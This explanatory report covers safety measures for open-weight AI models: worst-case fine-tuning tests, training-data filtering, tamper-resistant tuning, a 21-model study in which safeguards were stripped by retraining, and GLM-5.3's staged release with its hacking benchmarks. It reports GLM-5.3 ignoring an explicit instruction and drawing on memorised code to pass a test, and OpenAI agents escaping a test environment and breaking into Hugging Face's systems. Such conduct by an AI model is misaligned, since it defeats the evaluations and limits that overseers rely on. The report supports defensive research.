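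OpenAI also assumed a particular attacker, and its threat model did not include a company with more resources. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for legitimate reasons and publishes the result, which others then misuse. Zhang argues that developers should specify an attacker's skills, money, organisation and time before testing, so that readers can see which attackers a result covers.

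Tools that appear after a release are a bigger problem for hacking than for biology. Many of gpt-oss's failures came from poor planning and tool use, which better agent software could partly correct without changing the weights. OpenAI didn't test software that splits a job among several copies of a model, though it cites research showing that this can help.

The same software would improve other open-weight models, and many attackers would switch to a newer model anyway. The marginal risk from gpt-oss could therefore stay small while the total harm possible with open models grows. OpenAI's answer is mostly about future releases. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach High, and call for ways to prevent harmful retraining and for better defences across society. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a model's tools or agent abilities change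 significantly. If a model is already public, defenders can still use the results as a warning, and developers can use them to plan the next release.

### gpt-oss-safeguard, a filter with a policy the deployer writes

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight filter models made by retraining the two sizes of gpt-oss. Llama Guard comes with a standard list of hazards, but whoever deploys gpt-oss-safeguard writes the policy, which OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls "bring-your-own-policy". The deployer supplies the policy with the text to check, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before classifying the text. It can check users' messages, a chatbot's answers or whole conversations.

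A gaming forum could allow players to discuss killing characters but ban threats against other players, while a school could set stricter rules for the same language. Either could change its policy without retraining the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that the model also shows its reasoning, which helps a deployer find out whether an unclear rule caused a bad decision.

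This flexibility requires more computing power and time. The smaller version needs a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, and running either version on every message may be too slow for a busy service. On OpenAI's internal test with several policies, the larger version was right 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. A deployer would need to check the model's decisions on their own material before trusting it. TechInformed adds that a conventional classifier trained on many labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks.

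OpenAI did not repeat the worst-case test for these filters, reasoning that the August estimate still applied because the company had added no biology or cybersecurity data. That seems reasonable for two derivative models released less than three months later, but the estimate would be much weaker support for a release today.

### Worst-case tests in 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have published another worst-case test of an open model in 2026, but at least one other American company has. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab describes how it assessed two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The lab ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and retrained the models to test their worst-case capabilities. It concluded that releasing them was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

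Thinking Machines Lab says that finding a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling might make existing capabilities easier to use, for example because people can customise it or it handles images and audio. This partly covers the risks that a comparison of scores leaves out.

Large safety evaluations can still miss the worst case, which is what a skilled team could turn a model into after its release. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, reports 16,458 scored chat answers per model. It also describes 311 tasks in which models act as agents, including in web browsers and coding environments. These tests only measure how the models behave as released.

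Tse and colleagues want worst-case tests to be required before an open-weight release. They would require the most intensive tests for models that exceed the best closed models, and only simplified tests for models well below that level. This would spare most community developers the cost of imitating an attacker with a million-dollar computing budget.

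## Deep Ignorance: filtering training data so that safeguards last

OpenAI expected attackers to remove gpt-oss's refusals, so it measured what the model could do without them. A developer can also prepare for such attackers by keeping the model from learning dangerous material. In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open models, and the UK AI Security Institute reported that they had filtered text about biological threats out of their models' training data. Even after long retraining on the subject, the models had little knowledge of it, though they could still use dangerous text that someone gave them. Safeguards that developers add after the main training run have proved much weaker. In 2026, a study of 21 open-weight models found that testers could make all of them comply with harmful requests.

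### What counts as tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. An attacker with enough money could always train a new model without the safeguard, so *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker will spend only a small fraction of what the original training cost. It also requires the model to stay useful, because overwriting the weights with random numbers would permanently remove the dangerous knowledge but also everything else the model had learned.

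Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare testing a model's safeguards to certifying safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model's safeguards should likewise specify the attacker's methods and effort. Researchers usually measure effort in tokens of training text or in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after the model processes a batch of examples.

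### Filtering out biological threats

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. All had the same design and were trained on 550 billion tokens, but some were trained on filtered text and one on the original text, so the researchers could attribute differences between the models to the filtering.

The filter had two stages. In the first, Llama 3.3 70B produced a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be misused. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, passed immediately. In the second, a small classifier estimated whether each flagged document was really about the dangerous subject. It was trained on 198,184 examples, which included ordinary biology and general text.

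The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In the main part of training, they skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, 8.42% of the total. Training ended with 50 billion tokens of more specialised text and instructions. In this part, they again dropped every flagged document for one model (9.36%), but for another they dropped only those that the classifier also rejected (4.96%).

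Filtering was cheap, taking about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly $5,800 at the $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assumed for Olmo 3. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing power as training the model. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss of ability outside biology.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions are fairly harmless but cover knowledge related to biological weapons. A model can beat random guessing without that knowledge, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options together, and they compare the probability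 it assigns to each one.

On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after pre-training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

### How much retraining the models withstood

The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers retrained the models on the subject they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on text related to biological threats, more than ten times what safeguards added after pre-training could withstand.

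Retraining on harmless data did not change what the filtered models knew about biological threats, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. A hobbyist who retrained a filtered model on recipes would therefore be unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident, though she might weaken the model's refusals.

Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text used to train the models. One retraining run took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $70 at $2 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

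Deep Ignorance predicts that good training text will be harder to get than computing power. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably require scarcer expertise. However, nobody knows how much effort an attacker would need to collect text that works. This could be a serious obstacle for an amateur but a minor one for a well-funded group with its own biologists.

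Filtering also adds little protection if an equally capable unfiltered model is already public, so it would reduce risk most if the developers of the strongest open-weight models did it.

### Dangerous text in the prompt

To test whether the filtered models could use information they had never learned, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, a model had to answer from memory. In the open-book version, the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer. Although the filtered models lacked knowledge of the subject, they did well on the open-book version because they could still understand what they read.

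This is a serious limit for models that can search the web or read a user's files. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the text could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. That argument is weaker if the model explains a difficult paper to a novice or combines information from many papers.

However, the open-book test was easy in one respect, because the researchers had already found the right abstract for the model. Human experts are better than novices at finding information in their field, and Casper and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of models, though they knew of no direct test of this in large models. If so, a filtered model might be a poor research assistant even with a search engine.

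Circuit breaking helped here by making the filtered models worse at using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering gave the best overall results, but no combination of defenses worked when testers both retrained the model and supplied the text. For a hosted model, being able to use supplied text can even be an advantage, because a company could let trusted researchers connect the model to a database of sensitive biology and deny everyone else access to it.

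### Facts and behaviour

Filtering does not replace refusal training. Other researchers have filtered toxic text out of training data, and some of the resulting models were easier to trick into harmful answers, even after safety tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request requires no precise knowledge. A model can pick up this behaviour from many kinds of text, whereas a specific laboratory technique may appear in only a few documents.

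The researchers also tried training models on false information about biological threats. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the knowledge tests. The researchers think the false documents may have made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Tuning a finished model to resist changes

A developer who starts from someone else's base model can't filter its pre-training data. Hugging Face was in this position with Zephyr, as was Ai2 with Tülu 3. Tamper-resistant tuning would suit such developers better, because they could add it to a finished model.

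One of the best-known methods is TAR, from Tamirisa and colleagues. It starts with an ordinary safeguard, such as tuning that suppresses dangerous knowledge. The developer then repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model, measures how well the safeguard survives, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Training tries to minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

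$\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the safeguard survives the attack, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over different attacks. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between these aims.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ was crucial. With one version, the model learned to obstruct the simulated attacker only at the start, and the attacker soon recovered. Another version, which rewarded the model for remaining uncertain about the harmful text, obstructed the attacker throughout. The researchers tested the resulting model against up to 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps, and they later claimed 5,000.

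Qi, Wei and colleagues tested TAR and a second method, RepNoise, which is meant to turn a model's internal representation of harmful text into random noise. They tested the developers' own released models, using only the kinds of attack that the developers claimed these models could resist. When they repeated the original tests with the training examples in random order, both defences failed in some runs. In its worst runs, the RepNoise model became almost as harmful as Llama 2-Chat without the defence. Other small changes, such as using different training software, also weakened the defences.

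Unlearning methods, which try to make a trained model forget a subject, have fared no better. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More* (2025) reports that testers could undo leading methods within 16 steps. Casper and colleagues say that tamper-resistant tuning has withstood at most several hundred steps in outside tests, although developers often report thousands. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's post about the filtering research, argues that suppressing knowledge after training can plausibly work only when people use a model through a service that its developer monitors.

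The 10,000-step result for filtering also comes from the filter's developers, so it needs outside tests. Qi, Wei and colleagues showed that small choices in a test can greatly change the result, even when the developers have tried many attacks.

### The 21-model study

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. The University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, led the study. The team tested 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, most of them with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had tuned to resist attacks.

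The team modified models in nine ways, some with harmless intent and others malicious, and tried many settings for each. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted only modified models that kept at least 90% of their original score on a general knowledge test. Without this condition, they could have made Qwen3 8B look very dangerous even though its general knowledge score had fallen from 59% to 18%, which would make it less useful to an attacker.

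All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of change. For the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Early tests of two larger models gave similar results, with Qwen3 32B reaching 0.88 and Llama 3 70B reaching 0.93.

Not all of these models had strong safeguards to lose. Some were base models, and the chat version of Mistral 7B scored 0.64 before anyone changed it, so the results for the five defended models are more informative. TAR lowered the highest score by 0.12, but the TAR model got only about 18% on the general knowledge test even before the attacks, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Another defence, CRL, reduced the damage from harmless retraining but made almost no difference against malicious changes.

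The researchers also applied seven defences to models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a weakened attack. For example, after the team adjusted a defence called Booster, Qwen3 8B's harmfulness score under that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Such tuning might stop a casual attempt, but Hossain and colleagues found that a stronger attack still succeeded.

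Losing safeguards matters more for capable models. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that the difference in dangerous capability between models with and without safeguards grew with model size.

The 21-model study tested only refusals and did not include models with filtered training data, so it doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. The study's leaders don't treat the results as a reason to stop publishing weights. Sirisha Rambhatla, who directs the laboratory involved, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that open-weight models "remain essential to AI research and accountability". Saad Hossain, who led the study, wants governments to assess models more rigorously before buying them for public services.

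### Later experiments with filtering

Two later experiments used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a biography contains two sentences about a disease, a document filter has to keep or drop the entire biography, while a token filter can remove just the medical words.

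In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering left the model only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The filtered model scored about the same as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model. This answers one worry about filtering, that a model might need to understand a subject to recognise what it should refuse.

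In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives these amounts in millions of tokens.

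| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression raised the amount about twentyfold, but the model did slightly worse on general knowledge and biology questions. With document filtering alone, the model caught up after only 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a novel. That is far less than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, though the figures aren't directly comparable, because *Deep Ignorance* used larger models and tested whether they could answer questions about a different subject. A model may learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers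 long before it can answer hard questions about them. Still, the 300 million figure clearly isn't a general measure of how long filtering lasts.

The experiments also suggest different effects of model size. Rathi and Radford found that filtering left larger models further behind their unfiltered equivalents. Glarou and Jaggi found that larger models with document filtering needed no more text to catch up than smaller ones, and the largest needed slightly less. Larger filtered models may therefore lack more knowledge without being harder to teach. Neither experiment tested models above 1.8 billion parameters, so the effect on the largest open-weight models is uncertain.

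### Hacking skills and other open questions

Filtering may be much harder for hacking than for biology. A programmer who fixes a security flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it, and much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an open question for filtering. They note that filtering seems to work better for an entire field of science than for a narrow topic. Removing all programming from the training data would make a model useless to most developers, while removing only explicit hacking material might leave it able to work out much of the rest.

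*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports this overlap in an experiment with a related method, which puts a special marker before hazardous sentences in the training data instead of filtering them out. For biology, the researchers used general text to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. For cybersecurity, they also had to add harmless security material, because it resembles the hazardous material so closely that the model would otherwise tend to refuse harmless requests.

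Some developers already filter hacking material out of their training data. Reflection, for example, excludes malware source code and collections of exploits from the data for its Beam model, and also trains the model to refuse requests for such material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company calls Beam's ability to hack on its own "competent but clearly bounded", but measuring how much the filter contributed would require comparing Beam with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, as in *Deep Ignorance*.

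Results for biology also vary. OpenAI's filtering had no clear effect on gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of a filter may matter a great deal. Developers often don't publish how much text they removed, which makes it hard to tell why one filter worked and another didn't. A developer may discover a mistake only after a long training run, when fixing it could mean starting again. It is unclear how well filters work across languages and for images, or whether a model could derive dangerous knowledge from harmless documents. For these reasons, Tse and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

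Fully open developers are well placed to investigate, though they may have to withhold the documents they filter out. O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs, but released their models, code and training text.

Developers of popular open-weight models still rarely report using tamper-resistant methods. Casper and colleagues examined the most downloaded 2025 language model from each of ten organisations. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two and not always for pre-training. None mentioned training a model to resist tampering, though some may have done so without reporting it.

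## GLM-5.3: weights held back for two weeks

On 14 August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model but held back the weights because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. Z.ai spent two weeks on safety tests and stronger safeguards, then published the weights on 28 August. Developers call this staged release, in which a small group gets access before everyone else. It is one of the few options left for limiting the risk from hacking skills, which are hard to filter out of training data. The delay gave some defenders a head start, but two weeks added little because open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by months. Outside testers found that the published model's refusals barely hindered them, but it is much less clear how much harm the release has done.

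### Where the hacking skill came from

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training and writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The company used reinforcement learning in simulated workspaces, where the model attempted long programming jobs and a separate grader model scored the results. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them too.

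The model card calls the new skill "emergent", which is only partly right. Z.ai deliberately included tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but it apparently didn't plan for how much better the model would also become at exploiting them (turning them into working attacks). Z.ai's own tests show the difference. Kimi K3 is open-weight, while Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are closed.

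| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a working exploit | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: exploits completed within six hours, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was slightly better than the closed models at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. Japan's AI Safety Institute later tested GLM-5.3 and also found that its ability to develop exploits was more than double GLM-5.2's, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

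The base model, GLM-5.2, was already public, so a well-equipped group could in principle have added similar skills to it. OpenAI had considered this kind of attacker when it tested gpt-oss. But very few groups could do this, and by publishing GLM-5.3, Z.ai made the skills available to everyone else.

### From the hosted service to the download

Programmers could use GLM-5.3 from the first day through Z.ai's coding subscription, which cost $18 to $168 a month. Z.ai limited the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users, under what KrASIA calls a "trusted access" programme. The partners worked with the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

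Z.ai presented the release as good for defenders. It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers and said it had already found more than 2,400 flaws in 269 software projects, including one flaw in code written 40 years ago, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). Hugging Face had already used GLM-5.2 for defense, to investigate an intrusion in July.

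Trusted access no longer mattered much from 28 August, because people whom Z.ai had refused to verify could download the model and use it without an account. The downloaded model kept its trained refusals but none of the hosted service's other protections. Z.ai had acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people modified or used the model once it was published.

Hardware is the main practical barrier to running the model. The full version has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1,508 gigabytes, according to the German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Compressed versions range from 217 to 801 gigabytes, and the smallest has a clear loss of quality. A Mac costing about €10,000 can barely load a 467-gigabyte version. This cost rules out most hobbyists but not a company or criminal group with money. The model's page on the Hub has recorded 410,074 downloads in one month, although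 one user can account for many of them. The page also lists 37 compressed versions and 3 retrained ones.

KIberblick argues that the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can afford the hardware could have paid $20 for a hosted model. But it also notes that no provider can cut off someone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own machines. An attacker who expects to be caught may find that worth far more than the price of the hardware.

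### A safety review for the largest resellers

Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, but it wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3. KIberblick describes the text as close to MIT, since it lets people use, modify, retrain and sell the model, but with one added clause. A company must pass a safety review by Z.ai before any commercial use if both of these are true:

- It sells the model as a service, which means that it lets customers run or retrain the model with real control over the inputs and settings.
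- Together with its affiliates, it takes in more than $10 billion over twelve consecutive months.

Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out.

The clause seems aimed at big cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Z.ai requires them to filter and monitor use of the model, it could restore those safety protections for many users at once.

But revenue is a poor guide to risk. The clause doesn't cover a small hosting company with no abuse team or a group that runs the model privately, which is where someone planning an attack would probably go. The clause also has an obvious commercial use, because Z.ai sells access to GLM-5.3 itself and the review gives it a say over whether its largest potential competitors can sell it too.

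The clause does not cover the whole GLM-5.3 family. On 27 August, a day before the main release, Z.ai published GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, under the ordinary MIT licence. A cloud company of any size can offer Flash without a review. KIberblick expects Flash to matter more to most teams because they can run it.

### What outside testers found

The first government result came on 17 September from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the open-weight model most capable at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

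CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had already rated the previous model's hacking skills as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 also seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. NIST (2026) cautions that this result covers only attacks through prompts, not what people can do to a copy they host themselves.

Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which published its own assessment on 29 September. The assessment compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced in April and offered only to trusted defenders because of its hacking skills. GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

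In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers can do, though they accept that defenders can benefit too.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had chosen to restrict Mythos Preview, so it has both a commercial and a political interest in showing that an unrestricted release is dangerous. The safeguard comparison is also somewhat uneven, because Anthropic can surround Claude with filters, and almost any open-weight model would compare poorly with that. Still, the result helps show how much skill an attacker needs, because someone who can get past the refusals with simple techniques doesn't have to know how to retrain a model or pay to do it.

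In October, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, published results that support Anthropic's on this point. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 with the weights as Z.ai had released them, and the model didn't refuse a single task, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Irregular used its own benchmark, *CyScenarioBench*, which it designed because tests of isolated skills had become too easy to distinguish leading models. Each of the 13 scenarios is a simulated attack with several interdependent stages, and the model has to choose a route, coordinate the steps and recover when something fails.

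GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it started from a foothold in one application, moved through the simulated network and extracted the target data, writing and repairing its own tools. It failed every attempt at the other ten. Counting a scenario as completed after a single success is also generous, because every failed attempt on a real network risks alerting the defenders.

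Irregular also found a reason to doubt benchmark scores. It asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, then reviewed successful runs. In about 80% of the runs it reviewed, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which makes a planted change easier to spot. Even when Irregular explicitly forbade it to reproduce code from memory, the model repeatedly did so and got the right answer.

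This may affect Z.ai's score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests for publicly known flaws. Z.ai removed version histories and restricted internet access to stop the model from looking up answers, but neither step removes what a model memorized in training. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so it may inflate all the scores in that row without changing the order much. Even so, a high score is weaker evidence that a model can find new flaws in unfamiliar code.

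### The gap between open and closed models

In July 2026, before GLM-5.3, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months at hacking. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro and looked for earlier closed models that had performed about as well.

The evaluation used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

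The upper end of the range comes from simulated networks. In one, an attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also get stuck for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as losing track of a long plan.

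The estimate has other limits. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so a model that succeeded in them might not succeed against a well-protected company. The institute also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, which probably made the gap look slightly wider than it was. It warned that the figure couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the big jump in hacking skill that closed models made in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

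If Anthropic's exploit test is a fair guide, the open-weight GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview a little under five months after Anthropic announced it, which is within the institute's range. Other tests suggest a longer delay. Irregular first saw this sort of progress on multi-stage attacks with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released eight months before GLM-5.3. As in the British tests, open-weight models seem further behind on long attacks than on single exploits.

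The gap also varies between developers. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 could not run code of its choice on the target, the most severe outcome, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 tasks on average. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated that in general ability, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

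### What two weeks can buy

A two-week delay adds between 7% and 12% to a gap of four to seven months. If Z.ai waited two weeks before every release, its open-weight models would always be only two weeks further behind than they would be without the wait.

Most of defenders' work takes much longer than two weeks. Someone has to find a flaw, the software's maintainers have to write and test a fix, and then thousands of organisations have to install it. Before Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, defenders had four months with Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Z.ai's partners could add to that work in two weeks, but the earlier months probably mattered far more.

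Z.ai announced its two-week schedule before it had finished the review, which suggests that it didn't seriously expect to cancel the release, although a short delay can be enough for a developer to test a model and decide not to release it. Z.ai had helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which calls for worst-case tests before an open-weight release. A published test of that kind would have made the review easier to assess. KIberblick concludes that outsiders can't tell what the two weeks achieved.

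Z.ai said it would strengthen the safeguards before publishing the weights, but the model refused nothing when Irregular later ran 13 simulated attacks. The safeguards may have been even weaker at first, but they still offer little protection.

A commentary in Lawfare goes further and argues that nobody can keep dangerous models away from criminals. It says governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their own computer, and concentrate on better security for public and private systems. GLM-5.3 is decent evidence for the first claim. But defenders can't repair everything at once, so even if criminals will inevitably get these models, a delay of several months is still useful in a way that two weeks isn't.

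### The argument over harm

Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His post linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. OpenAI, like Anthropic, competes with Z.ai. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

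Nathan Lambert, who led the work on Tülu 3 and writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to warnings of this kind on 6 October, when the weights had been public for more than five weeks. He argued that GLM-5.3 was by all measures as capable as Mythos Preview, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more attacks, but "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

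Brockman and Lambert both expected attacks to accelerate, so they disagree less than they seem to. Lambert's argument works better against stronger claims, such as one he quotes from the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. Five weeks without a visible disaster is evidence against a prediction that one would follow quickly, because people would have noticed a wave of attacks that shut down hospitals or payment systems, even without knowing which model the attackers had used.

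The lack of reported attacks is much weaker evidence about smaller or slower harm. Victims may not discover a break-in for months, and may never disclose it. Even when they disclose one, investigators usually see what the attacker did to the network, not the software on the attacker's own computer. Z.ai can't help them, because it has no records of what people do with downloaded copies.

As a hypothetical example, suppose attackers used GLM-5.3 in 20 serious attacks. If investigators had a 1 in 20 chance of identifying and naming the model in each case, there would be a 36% chance that the public never heard of its role in any of them. If their chance was 1 in 4, that figure would fall to 0.3%. A lack of reports is good evidence of safety only if somebody would probably have reported the model's role, which is doubtful for a model that people run privately.

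More incidents followed in October, although it's hard to tell what part any one model played. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a group that targeted an estimated 62 organisations and stole data with AI agents, whose actions people approved. Researchers could study the group's methods because it had left some of its systems exposed. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that a suspected China-linked attacker took full control of 25 servers with AI-assisted exploits and reached a network affiliated with the US government.

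People began to call the month "Black October". The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) explains that the name covers both a wave of reported incidents and a surge in flaws that people found with AI's help. Finding more flaws isn't necessarily bad, since defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it. But attackers can also read announcements of these flaws and target anyone who hasn't yet installed the fix.

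In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) returned to his earlier argument. He largely stood by it but was "nervous about it", and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs. He also discussed an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Lambert pointed out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, so finding an exploit is only one step towards doing harm.

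Evidence that an attacker used GLM-5.3 would not by itself show that the release made the attack possible. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was a close substitute for finding known flaws, scoring 83.3% on CyberGym against GLM-5.3's 84.5%. GLM-5.3 was far better than Kimi K3 at building exploits, and the providers of the closed models that outperformed it could refuse requests and ban users. An attack that depended on a difficult new exploit would therefore be much stronger evidence against the release than one that used a known flaw.

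## The Hugging Face Hub: deciding which modified models to host

After Z.ai published GLM-5.3, people began uploading modified versions to the Hub, including some they had deliberately altered to stop refusing requests. Hugging Face didn't train these models, so it can only decide whether to host them and on what terms. Its content policy prohibits models made for hacking or for sexual images of people who haven't consented, but it doesn't prohibit models just because they no longer refuse. In July 2026 the Hub hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having no safeguards. Hugging Face has removed some models that clearly broke its rules and left similar ones up. Nvidia has agreed to buy the company and would have the final say over these decisions after the sale.

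### What a host can do

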